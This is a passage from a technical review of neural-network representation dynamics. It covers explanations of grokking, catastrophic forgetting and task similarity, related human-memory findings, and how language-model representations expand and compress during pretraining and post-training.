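The grokking rate gives the time a network takes to generalise, but not how long after memorisation this happens, because the effective loss leaves out the decoder. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and sorted the results into four phases. They counted accuracy as high if it passed 90 per cent within 100,000 steps.

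| Phase | High training accuracy | High accuracy on unseen sums | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | |
| Confusion | no | no | |

A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorisation. According to the two-point theory, this is because a faster decoder raises A_high and makes inputs with the same target more likely to stay apart. Comprehension required embeddings that learned somewhat faster than the decoder. When the decoder was extremely slow, the network still generalised, but late, because the decoder took so long to train. Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorisation, and Liu and colleagues regard it as a result of poorly chosen settings.

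They also trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 53. Its embeddings showed no visible structure while it was memorising, but formed a circle by the time it answered all unseen sums correctly. With strong dropout in the decoder, the model generalised in under 1,000 steps, without the delay after memorisation.

### Spread within classes

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, attribute the delay to within-class variability, which falls towards zero in neural collapse. To fit the training data, the output layer only has to separate the training representations. The representations of unseen inputs from the same class may still be so scattered that many fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

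Their bound on the error is simplest with two classes that have the same spread and lie equally far from the boundary. Let v be the variance of a class's representations over all possible inputs, and m the distance from the class mean to the boundary, both measured after dividing the representations by their greatest length. The share of errors is then at most

1 / (1 + m²/v).

If m is 0.3, a variance of 0.09 allows an error rate of up to 50 per cent, while a variance of 0.01 allows up to 10 per cent.

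Sakamoto and Sato prove that the training loss becomes small within a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. They also prove that the variance of the training representations becomes small within a number of steps proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, 1/η is 1,000 and 1/(λη) is 100,000. These results are upper limits, so the variance could fall sooner. The evidence that it falls later than the loss therefore comes mainly from experiments.

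In a network trained on MNIST, the variance fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted the training images. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. After 100,000 steps, accuracy was still only 88 per cent on test images, compared with 100 per cent on training images.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, found instead that in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the representations of each class were already drawing together during memorisation, before accuracy on unseen examples rose. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a loss term that rewarded keeping the representations of each class spread out. The classes didn't collapse, yet accuracy on unseen images was as high as in ordinary training.

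The second result is compatible with Sakamoto and Sato's bound, because a large variance doesn't have to cause errors. The disagreement about timing is harder to resolve, partly because Han and colleagues divided the variance by the squared distances between class means, while Sakamoto and Sato divided it by the squared length of the longest representation.

### The smallest weights that fit

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) explains the delay through the size of the weights, using a network that learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at −1 and 1. Both weights have the same gradient, so they rise together to about 0 and 2. The network now fits its example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Any two weights that add up to 2 would fit equally well. Weight decay slowly moves the network to the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 1 and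 1, which gives 8 for 3 + 5.

If the loss is the squared error plus λ(w₁² + w₂²), the training error shrinks at a rate of about 4 and the gap between the weights shrinks at a rate of 2λ. With λ = 0.01, the gap shrinks 200 times more slowly than the error. The time to generalise grows in proportion to 1/λ, as in Sakamoto and Sato's result.

Musat proves a general version for very small learning rates and weight decay. Close to the set of weights with zero loss, the gradient of the loss points directly towards or away from the set, so it doesn't move the weights along the set. Only weight decay does, in the direction that reduces the size of the weights fastest. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, independently reached a very similar result. Luo and Gagné (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, describe the space of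 possible weights as nested regions, with random starting weights in an outer shell, memorising solutions in a shell inside it and generalising solutions at the core.

Weight decay can also keep hidden representations moving when there is no error left to correct, as it does when added to the two-point theory. In a wide network with two layers, Musat assumes that the output weights are always the smallest ones that fit the training data. Their total squared size is then

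Tr(Yᵀ (HHᵀ)⁻¹ Y),

where H has one row for each input's hidden representation, Y has one row for each target, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Take two inputs whose representations have length 1 and dot product c. If each class has its own output neuron, the formula gives 2/(1 + c) for inputs of the same class and 2/(1 − c²) for inputs of different classes.

| Dot product, c | Same class | Different classes |
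|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 10.53 |

Fitting the targets takes smaller output weights when inputs of the same class have similar representations, and larger ones when inputs of different classes do. Weight decay can therefore draw together the representations of inputs in the same class and separate those of different classes, even at zero training loss.

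To test the theory, Musat simulated only the movement of the embeddings in a network that added numbers modulo 37. The simulation recalculated the output weights at every step, so the training error was exactly zero throughout. Yet accuracy on unseen sums stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000, while the embeddings formed circles. In this case, slow movement of the hidden layer was enough to produce the whole delay.

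### Grokking without weight decay

Other networks grok without weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues that used plain gradient descent. Their network first fitted the data with its starting features (lazy training) and generalised only after those features had changed (rich training). The delay appeared only with an intermediate amount of data. The recurrent networks that learned parity also merged their states without weight decay.

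In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solve a model in which a weak signal causes the delay. Each input contains one number equal to ε times the correct label (1 or −1) and many random numbers unrelated to the label. With 400 examples and 360 random numbers per input, chance correlations let the network fit most of the training labels quickly. The weights on the number that carries the label grow much more slowly, at a rate proportional to ε, so the delay is longer when ε is smaller.

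Weight decay isn't necessary in this model, and too much of it prevents generalisation. When ε is 0.01 and weight decay is 0.001, the best solution gives the reliable number no weight. Smaller amounts of weight decay only reduce that number's influence. The weight-norm account therefore describes one cause of slow learning, but other causes can produce the same curves.

### Neurons that repel

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, divides grokking in a network with one hidden layer into three stages:

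1. The output layer fits the training data using the random responses of the hidden neurons, which hardly change.
2. Each hidden neuron learns a feature independently of the others.
3. The neurons begin to interact, and the gradient directs them towards features that are still missing.

For modular addition, the features are waves that rise and fall a fixed number of times as the input number goes from zero to its maximum. If there are M numbers, there are M² possible pairs, and Tian shows that a random training set preserves these features once it contains on the order of M log M of those pairs. The required fraction is proportional to (log M)/M, so it falls by a factor of about 3.6 between M = 23 and M = 127. This is further evidence that Liu and colleagues' 40 per cent is not a general constant.

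When weight decay is weak, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer at the end of the first stage is proportional to the strength of weight decay. In Tian's main experiment, which used 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 71, the network grokked only with weight decay.

The repulsion occurs in the third stage. Suppose two neurons' responses to the training inputs, f₁ and f₂, each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. Tian's formula uses the inverse of the table of dot products between neurons. Ignoring weight decay, the term that drives the first neuron is proportional to

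2.78 f₁ − 2.22 f₂.

The minus sign pushes the first neuron away from the pattern the second already responds to. If the dot product were −0.8, the sign would be positive.

This is a force between neurons and not between inputs. The following example shows how different the two can be.

| Input | Neurons 1 and 2 before | Neurons 1 and 2 after |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
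| C | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The two neurons start with identical responses and end up responding to different inputs, but no representational distance changes. A and B remain at the same point, and C stays 1.41 units from both.

*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) tested the repulsion rule on Tian's modular-addition task, using the 200 pairs of neurons with the most similar responses. The sign of the force agreed with the rule for 86.5 per cent of pairs at epoch 50 and 98.5 per cent at epoch 300. With ReLU neurons, agreement reached 100 per cent by epoch 500.

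These figures are weak evidence for repulsion as a cause of grokking. The rule follows from the algebra of matrix inverses and holds for any activations, trained or random. Xu's simplified formula also satisfies it exactly, so the disagreements probably come from rounding errors. The median similarity within the 200 pairs also rose from 0.20 to 0.64 between epochs 50 and 300, so the most similar neurons at each checkpoint were becoming more alike overall, despite any repulsion.

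Xu also looked for weight updates concentrated in two directions, as a sign of repulsion. Among networks whose neurons square their input, this pattern appeared in all 15 that grokked and in none of the 15 trained without weight decay. However, it appeared about 35 epochs after accuracy on unseen sums had reached 99 per cent. It did not appear in any of the ReLU networks, although they also grokked.

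A separate comparison supports the link between weight decay and delay. When Xu reduced weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the time to reach 50 per cent accuracy on unseen sums rose from 174 epochs to 1,094. This is less than the tenfold increase that a strict 1/λ rule predicts, and the 1,094 figure comes from a single run.

### Changing the representations directly

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) tested whether compressing the hidden representations speeds up generalisation. After the network had been given time to fit the training data, a penalty reduced the representations' variance outside a chosen number of main directions. In modular addition, the average time to grok fell from about 362,000 steps to 7,000. The penalty also shortened the delay in modular division and in composing permutations.

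Compression alone doesn't seem to be enough for generalisation. Without the penalty, the participation ratio of the deepest layer halved after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the networks generalised only after 250,000 to 500,000. Forcing the representations into eight or fewer directions worked more slowly and less reliably than allowing 16 to 64. The penalty also shrinks the activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Still, Kazanskii changed the representations and the timing changed greatly, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

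### Beyond arithmetic

The parallelogram theory depends on an operation that combines two items, so it doesn't transfer directly to photographs or text. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) proposes a broader cause, the symmetries of the task, and applies the idea to problems such as filling in missing distances in a graph. Tian's description of features as waves is also specific to arithmetic-like tasks, although the first stage, in which the output layer learns before the hidden layer, could occur in other tasks too.

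The variance and norm accounts require fewer assumptions about the task. Sakamoto and Sato report results for several datasets, and for convolutional networks and transformers as well as the MNIST network. But they produced grokking on MNIST by making the starting weights eight times their usual size, so grokking may be rare with ordinary settings. Musat's proof covers the squared loss but not cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can keep falling as the outputs grow, so there may be no set of zero-loss solutions at finite weights for the network to move along.

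Han and colleagues delayed generalisation in ordinary image classifiers and in language models trained to classify sentences. They used a penalty to keep the networks away from flat solutions, where small changes to the output weights hardly affect the loss. With the penalty in place throughout, accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images stayed near 60 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent at best. When they removed the penalty at epoch 200 and added standard regularisation, accuracy rose sharply. Removing a penalty that holds accuracy down would produce a late rise whatever causes ordinary grokking, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their delay and ordinary grokking may have different mechanisms.

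## Why do moderately similar inputs interfere most?

Training a neural network on a second task can damage what it learned from the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In several experiments, the damage was greatest when the two tasks were moderately similar. Very different tasks rely on different features, so changes made for one hardly affect the other. Nearly identical tasks can use the same features in the same way. Moderately similar tasks share features but need somewhat different outputs from them, so learning the second overwrites part of the first. Studies of human memory have found a similar pattern, but probably for a different reason.

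### Which layers forget

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The two tasks had separate output layers but shared all the others. Using CKA, the normalised similarity score described earlier, they compared each shared layer before and after training on the second task. The layers near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a lot.

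They then tested whether these changes caused the forgetting. The network learned the second task about equally well with its lowest layers frozen. Resetting the highest layers to their weights from the end of the first task significantly raised accuracy on that task, while resetting the lowest layers helped much less. Two common remedies for forgetting, replay and elastic weight consolidation, also worked mainly by keeping the higher layers stable. Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training, and elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Wider networks learned each task better but forgot about as much.

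### Does similarity help or hurt?

Two experiments seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to tell two objects apart, such as a ship and a truck, and then learned a second pair. It forgot the first pair less when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals. In the other, a network learned two classes of animals and two of objects, and then trained on a pair of objects. This time the network forgot the similar classes more, with accuracy falling further for the objects than for the animals.

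Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to what the first task required. A network trained only to tell ships from trucks hasn't been trained to represent animals and objects differently. It still represents cats and horses fairly similarly to ships and trucks, so learning to classify these animals causes more forgetting than a slightly more similar task would. A network that has learned all four classes together already represents animals and objects differently, so further training on objects interferes little with what it learned about animals. The relevant similarity therefore depends on the network's earlier training as well as on the images.

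To test this, researchers added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. They then made a series of second tasks by blending images and labels from the first task with those from a dissimilar one. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate blends.

### Overlap and error

Ramasesh and colleagues explain the curve with a model in which the second task changes only the output weights. Each input's hidden representation g(x) stays fixed, so the gradient kernel for two inputs x and x′ is g(x) · g(x′). If this overlap is zero for every pair of old and new inputs, the network forgets nothing. But a large overlap doesn't always cause forgetting. If the second task repeats the first task's data, the network continues its earlier training.

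An example with one input per task shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the two representations have length 1 and dot product c, and the network has learned to output 1 for the first input, using the smallest weights that fit. Its output for the second input is then c. If the second target is y, training has to correct an error of y − c, and this changes the first output by

c(y − c).

| Overlap, c | Change if both targets are 1 | Change if the second target is −1 |
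|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

A peak in interference at moderate similarity depends on similar inputs having similar targets. When the targets agree, a larger overlap between the representations means that more of the correction for the second input also affects the first, but there is less to correct, so the damage is greatest when the overlap is about half. When the targets conflict, the damage keeps growing with overlap, because two inputs with the same representation can't have different outputs. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* also treats similarity of input features and similarity of outputs as separate quantities, in a linear model.

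In this explanation, hidden representations don't move. This is a simplification, because several of the higher hidden layers did change in the experiments.

### One student, two teachers

In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied a model in which the features can move. There are two tasks, and each is to copy a fixed "teacher" network with one hidden neuron. The "student" network has two hidden neurons, enough to copy both teachers, and separate output weights for each task. The similarity of the tasks is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights, so 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error throughout training, and these closely matched simulations in which each input consisted of 10,000 numbers.

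Forgetting was again greatest at intermediate similarity. With unrelated teachers, the error on the first task stayed low for a while after the switch and then rose modestly. With identical teachers, it rose quickly and then fell partway back. The quick rise probably came from the second task's output weights, which at first send misleading gradients into the shared features. Ramasesh and colleagues found that their classifiers forgot less when they trained only the new output layer for the first few epochs.

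Lee and colleagues hypothesize that a student can easily give each of two unrelated teachers its own neuron, but that correlated teachers are harder to separate. On the second task, the student improved faster at first when the teachers were more similar, but its error then stopped falling unless the teachers were nearly unrelated. A student starting from random weights would have learned the second teacher without difficulty.

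Tasks can also share features without using them in the same way. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones could rely on the same features with different output weights. Conversely, counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same output weights. Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of both the features and the output weights in simulations of networks with many hidden neurons. When they held one kind of similarity fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other.

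They found that temporary forgetting was smallest when the features were unrelated and the output weights identical, but forgetting at the end of training was smallest when the tasks were identical. They also cite a study of lazy training by Doan and colleagues in which more similar tasks led to more forgetting. Features hardly change in lazy training, but that alone doesn't explain why forgetting didn't peak at moderate similarity, because the earlier example with fixed representations does have a peak there when the targets agree.

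### Wrong answers from intact features

A network can fail on an old task even though its hidden representations still separate the old classes. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call this shallow forgetting in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*. In deep forgetting, even a new linear classifier trained on the hidden representations can't separate the old classes. The researchers trained image classifiers on sequences of ten tasks and varied how many old examples the networks could replay. A small store of examples prevented deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting disappeared only when the store held nearly all the old data. The gap between shallow and deep forgetting was largest when all tasks shared one output layer. Networks pretrained on a large general dataset showed almost no deep forgetting.

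Neural collapse helps explain the gap. The representations of the few stored examples of each old class shrink almost to a point, so many different boundaries separate these clusters perfectly. The rest of each class, which the network no longer trains on, stays more spread out, and many of those boundaries cut through it. The stored examples give no information about which boundaries would avoid this. They also end up too far from the centre to represent their class accurately.

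Without replay, the representations of old classes start to behave like those of classes the network has never seen. On average, they no longer differ along the directions that separate the current classes. Some differences remain in other directions, but weight decay gradually erases them. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, it multiplies these differences by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. In one of their experiments, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, so the differences would take about 69,000 steps to halve. However, the theory covers only late training, and much forgetting probably happens soon after a new task begins.

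These results suggest that the changes Ramasesh and colleagues measured in the higher layers may only move the representations of old classes to places where the output layer misclassifies them, without mixing the classes together.

### A test in reinforcement learning

It is unclear whether forgetting peaks at moderate similarity in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained programs to find short routes through a graph and then through an altered version of it. A hundred trials with graphs of three sizes gave no statistically significant evidence that similarity alone affects forgetting. For the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was highest for the most and least similar graphs, the opposite of the expected pattern.

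This is weak evidence against the peak. The results varied widely, and few pairs of graphs fell at the extremes. The measure also counted any change in route length as forgetting, even an improvement. Most importantly, the program stored the value of each move in a table and had no hidden layer, so the study doesn't test explanations that depend on shared features.

### Memories that move apart

When two inputs have the same target, gradient descent tends to draw their representations together. Some studies of human memory have found the opposite. In a study by Favila and colleagues (2016), people learned which face went with each of a set of scenes, which included similar pairs such as two barns. The researchers then measured activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The activity patterns for two barns were less alike than those for unrelated scenes when the barns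 shared a face, and about as similar as those for unrelated scenes when the barns had different faces.

Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories*, explain such results with a U-shaped learning rule. The rule multiplies the activity of two connected neurons and changes the connection according to the product:

- A low product leaves the connection unchanged.
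- A moderate product weakens it.
- A high product strengthens it.

The rule depends on how strongly one memory is activated when a person recalls another, and uses no targets or errors. If looking at one barn barely activates the memory of the other, neither memory changes. Moderate activation weakens the second memory's connections to the neurons it shares with the first, and the two representations move apart (differentiation). Strong activation strengthens them, and the representations move together (integration). A shared face gives activity an extra path from one barn's representation to the other's, which may raise the second memory's activation from low to moderate.

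Ritvo and colleagues also applied the rule to a study of colour memory by Chanales and colleagues (2021). Participants learned pairs of objects that were identical except for their colour, and each object was paired with its own face. They then saw a face with a colourless version of the object and chose the object's colour on a colour wheel. When the two colours were 72 or 48 degrees apart, people recalled them accurately. At 24 degrees, their answers shifted away from the other object's colour, but this repulsion disappeared at 6 degrees.

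In the simulation of this study, each memory activates six hidden neurons, and the two memories share between none and five of them.

| Neurons in common | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No change |
| 2 | The memories move apart |
| 3, 4 or 5 | The memories move together |

Suppose the two memories share two neurons and the network recalls the first memory. Inhibition, which limits how many neurons can be active, rises and falls during each trial. When it falls, the second memory's other four neurons become moderately active, and the learning rule cuts their connections to the two shared neurons. The next time the second memory appears, only those four of its original six neurons respond. Because the layer allows six active neurons, two new ones also become active, on the side away from the first memory's colour. If each active neuron counts as 1, the squared distance between the representations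 rises from 8 to 12.

The model predicts that separation is asymmetric and fast. Only the second memory moves, because the two no longer compete once it has moved. In the simulations of colour memory, separation always happened between the first and second rounds of training. With a low learning rate, the connections remained after the first trial, and the shared neurons became active again and pulled the second memory back. Integration didn't need a high learning rate, because each small step towards the other memory made the next step more likely.

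Some evidence supports the prediction about speed. Ritvo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wanjia and colleagues in which the hippocampal patterns for similar scenes separated abruptly, at about the time people could first recall the correct associations with confidence. The predicted asymmetry is harder to test because researchers would need to know which memory came to mind first.

The simulations show that the U-shaped rule can produce these results, but not that the brain uses it. Ritvo and colleagues set the initial connections and adjusted the parameters by hand. Their network also brings very similar colours together, which the colour-memory study did not find, perhaps because colours 6 degrees apart have little room to move closer. A more serious problem for the model is a 2021 study by Molitor and colleagues, which found the reverse of what it predicts in part of the hippocampus.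 Lower activity of the competing memory was associated with integration, and higher activity with differentiation.

### Similar curves from different causes

The forgetting curve and the colour-memory curve both peak at moderate similarity, but the first plots how much accuracy a network loses on an old task, while the second plots how far a remembered colour shifts away from another. Their horizontal axes also differ, and nothing shows that 24 degrees on a colour wheel corresponds to a particular overlap between two tasks.

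The proposed mechanisms differ most at high similarity. In the network example with matching targets, nearly identical inputs cause little forgetting because little error is left to correct. Under the U-shaped rule, highly similar memories change a great deal, but the direction of learning reverses, pulling them together instead of pushing them apart.

Learning rate and shared targets can help tell the mechanisms apart. In the network example, the final damage is c(y − c) at any learning rate that lets training converge. In the memory model, a low learning rate prevents separation. A shared target makes two representations more likely to merge under gradient descent but can push them apart under the U-shaped rule. The brain may well use both kinds of learning, and Ritvo and colleagues describe their rule as a supplement to learning from errors.

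### Generalising and telling inputs apart

Similar representations make it easier to apply what was learned about one input to another, but harder to tell the two apart. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando et al., 2025) proves exact limits on this trade-off for a simple model. The model receives two items and a third, the probe, and must choose the item closer to the probe. It can only detect whether each item lies within a fixed range of the probe, so it guesses when both items are in range or neither is.

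Let b be the share of all possible inputs that lie within range of any given one. Exactly one item is in range with probability 2b(1 − b), and that item is always the closer one. In all other cases the model guesses and is right half the time. Its chance of generalising correctly is therefore

½ + b(1 − b).

In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items. The model makes mistakes only when the other item is in range too, so its chance of success is

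1 − b/2.

| Share of inputs in range, b | Correct generalisation | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Generalisation is best when the range covers half of all inputs. Up to that point, better generalisation comes at the cost of identification, and beyond it both get worse. Larger numbers of items make identification much harder. With b at 0.5, the chance of success falls from 75 per cent for two items to 47 per cent for four and 20 per cent for ten. (The term b(1 − b) has the same form as the forgetting curve for matching targets, although one describes success and the other damage.)

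The trade-off comes from the limited range, not from similarity itself. If the model could compare even very weak similarities exactly, it could do both tasks almost perfectly by letting similarity fall steeply with distance. The formulas also assume that inputs are spread evenly. Generalisation gets worse when some regions are more crowded.

Nurisso and colleagues found a comparable pattern in a small ReLU network that learned to judge distances between points on a circle. Identification and generalisation both improved at first, but later in training generalisation declined while identification kept improving. They also trained an image classifier to identify bird species and judge which species were more closely related. Giving more weight to relatedness improved those judgements but worsened identification.

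The tests on language models are less direct. The task was to choose which of two people was born closer to a given year, and the models did worse when that year was far from both birth years. This suggests a limited range, but the test did not measure identification.

### Lumpers and splitters

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues compared people and networks on the same tasks. They had 305 people learn where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer position, such as 120 degrees clockwise. Participants then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same, 30 degrees different or 180 degrees different. Finally, they returned to the first six plants, with no feedback on the winter positions.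 For each participant, the researchers trained a linear network with one hidden layer on the same sequence.

Both people and networks began the second task more accurately when the two angles were more similar. But when they returned to the first plants, they more often wrongly used the second task's angle if it differed from the first by 30 degrees than if it differed by 180. The networks switched entirely to the new angle after the 30-degree change and kept the old one after the 180-degree change. People were about 20 percentage points more likely to use the new angle after the smaller change. This may be because tasks with similar angles used the same directions in the networks' hidden space, while tasks with opposite angles used separate ones.

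The study by Holton and colleagues doesn't show that interference peaks at moderate similarity. They measured interference only in the two groups whose tasks had different angles, because when both tasks had the same angle, they couldn't tell which task's angle a person was using.

Some people, called lumpers, applied one angle to all the plants. They learned the second task faster and could work out a plant's winter position without having received winter feedback on it, but they had more interference. Others, called splitters, avoided interference and remembered individual plants in more detail, but they gained less from the first task and generalised poorly. Networks in the rich regime behaved like lumpers, and those in the lazy regime behaved like splitters. This similarity in behaviour doesn't show what causes the difference in people.

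Menghi, Johnston and colleagues found in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* that similarity can also make tasks harder to learn. People who trained on tasks with a similar underlying structure did worse than people whose tasks differed. In brain recordings, activity patterns were correlated for the similar tasks and anticorrelated for the different ones. With practice, the gap in performance narrowed and the patterns for the similar tasks moved towards anticorrelation. A neural network likewise needed more training to separate its representations of similar tasks. In Holton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, similarity may have helped at first because reusing an angle that was only 30 degrees off gave a nearly correct answer straight away.

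## How do representations move in language models?

In the language models that researchers have tracked through pretraining, hidden representations first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread out, and later concentrated again. Further training on instructions and human preferences spread them out, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers compressed them. These results describe whole layers. Other studies have measured how a training step on one response changes the probability of another, but few have followed particular pairs of inputs through the hidden layers.

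### Inputs and classes

An input to a language model is a token together with all the tokens before it, so "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" are two inputs with two representations. The target is the next token, so each token in the vocabulary can count as a class.

The classes in a language model are the tokens it can predict, and they are very different from the ten digits of MNIST. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out that tokens far outnumber the hidden layer's dimensions, that some tokens are much more common than others, and that very similar contexts can have different next tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the even arrangement in neural collapse would need 49,999 dimensions, but hidden layers typically have a few thousand.

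Ambiguity also hinders collapse. Suppose "She drank a cup of" continues with "tea" in 60 per cent of cases and "coffee" in 40 per cent. The model does best by predicting these proportions, which leaves some error on every example. Training therefore never reaches the terminal phase, in which accuracy is perfect.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped hidden vectors by the token that came next and sorted those tokens into ten broad categories. In 13 of 14 trained models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance came from differences between contexts that shared the same next token. Differences between the categories accounted for 4 to 12 per cent.

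Some spread is unavoidable, because if every context followed by "tea" or "coffee" had the same representation, the model would give the same odds of tea to coffee in all of them, even after "herbal". For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread must be at least proportional to the information context gives about which of the two comes next. In the trained models, the tokens' average representations were also farther apart in categories where context gave more of this information. Total variance showed no such relationship, so it is unclear how much of the large spread within each token's contexts is useful.

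### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues studied OLMo and Pythia, two families of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The OLMo models had 1 to 7 billion weights and the Pythia models 160 million to 12 billion. The researchers gave each checkpoint 15,000 pieces of web text and recorded the last layer's vector for the last token of each piece.

They measured effective rank and how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. If the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i^α, a larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With four directions, their version of effective rank is 3.46 when α is 1 and 2.43 when α is 2.

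The training loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry changed direction twice:

- **Warm-up.** While the learning rate was still rising, the representations rapidly collapsed onto a few directions. The models' output was repetitive and took little account of the context.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank then grew two- to threefold.
- **Compression.** Later, variance became concentrated in the strongest directions again, and the effective rank fell.

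Intermediate layers followed the same pattern. The largest OLMo model may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

The Pythia models memorised short word sequences during the expansion. Li and colleagues compared their predictions with those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts the next token from what followed that run. On trivia questions, the run was at most five tokens long in 89 per cent of cases. Agreement between the two kinds of model rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the Pythia models' improvement on the trivia questions came during the compression.

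Other measurements agree only in part. Abrahao found that the share of variance that lay between categories in Pythia models jumped at steps 32 to 64 and peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps. It had fallen to 5 to 7 per cent by the middle of training, and later partly recovered in four of six model sizes. This fits a pattern in which representations first concentrate in a few broad directions, then expand, then concentrate again. But *NITP* (2026), which proposes a different training objective, reports that effective rank under standard next-token training fell rapidly and never recovered. That study used every token in a batch rather than only the last token of each sequence, which might explain the difference.

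Model size may matter too. Li and colleagues saw the three phases even in models with fewer than a billion weights, but *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found that models with fewer than 7 billion weights had difficulty compressing late in training. That paper measures compression by how much information about the input remains.

### Frequent tokens and a narrow layer

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model with an output layer and the cross-entropy loss. Each token j has a vector of output weights, wⱼ. If f is the representation of a context, c is the correct next token and pⱼ is the predicted probability of token j, one step of gradient descent changes f by

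Δf = η (w_c − Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ).

The representation moves towards the correct token's output vector and away from the average of all the output vectors, weighted by each token's predicted probability. For example, if the model gives "the" a probability of 0.7, "tea" 0.2 and "coffee" 0.1, and the correct token is "tea", the change is proportional to 0.8 w_tea − 0.7 w_the − 0.1 w_coffee. Each output vector also moves towards the representations of contexts in which its token comes next and away from those of other contexts.

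Frequent tokens produce more of these steps, so their contexts separate first, during the warm-up. The representations then expand as the model becomes more confident about frequent tokens. The layer has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so no unused directions are left when the rare tokens begin to separate. The model reuses existing directions, and the strongest one grows the most, so the effective rank falls.

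In the small model, the compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common, when the layer was wide enough for every token, or when squared loss replaced cross-entropy. These results don't establish that uneven token frequencies, a narrow layer and cross-entropy cause the phases in real language models.

The small model also leaves out most interaction between inputs. Its inputs are perpendicular to one another, so a training step on one context can't move another's representation through the shared encoder, and contexts can affect one another only through the output vectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for text.

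### Geometry after pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before release. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

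Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model, rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

They link the expansion to weaker performance on unfamiliar data, but the evidence is indirect. They fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of a small OLMo model on the same set of conversations. The later checkpoints had a lower loss on new conversations from that set but a higher loss on a different set. Their win rate against versions fine-tuned on the second set also fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, so it can't show that expansion during fine-tuning caused the loss of robustness.

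The drawback of reinforcement learning was less varied output. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the starting model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. For example, suppose a model solves one problem in 5 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent, and training raises its success rate on the first to 50 per cent but lowers it on the second to zero. The expected share of problems solved is as follows.

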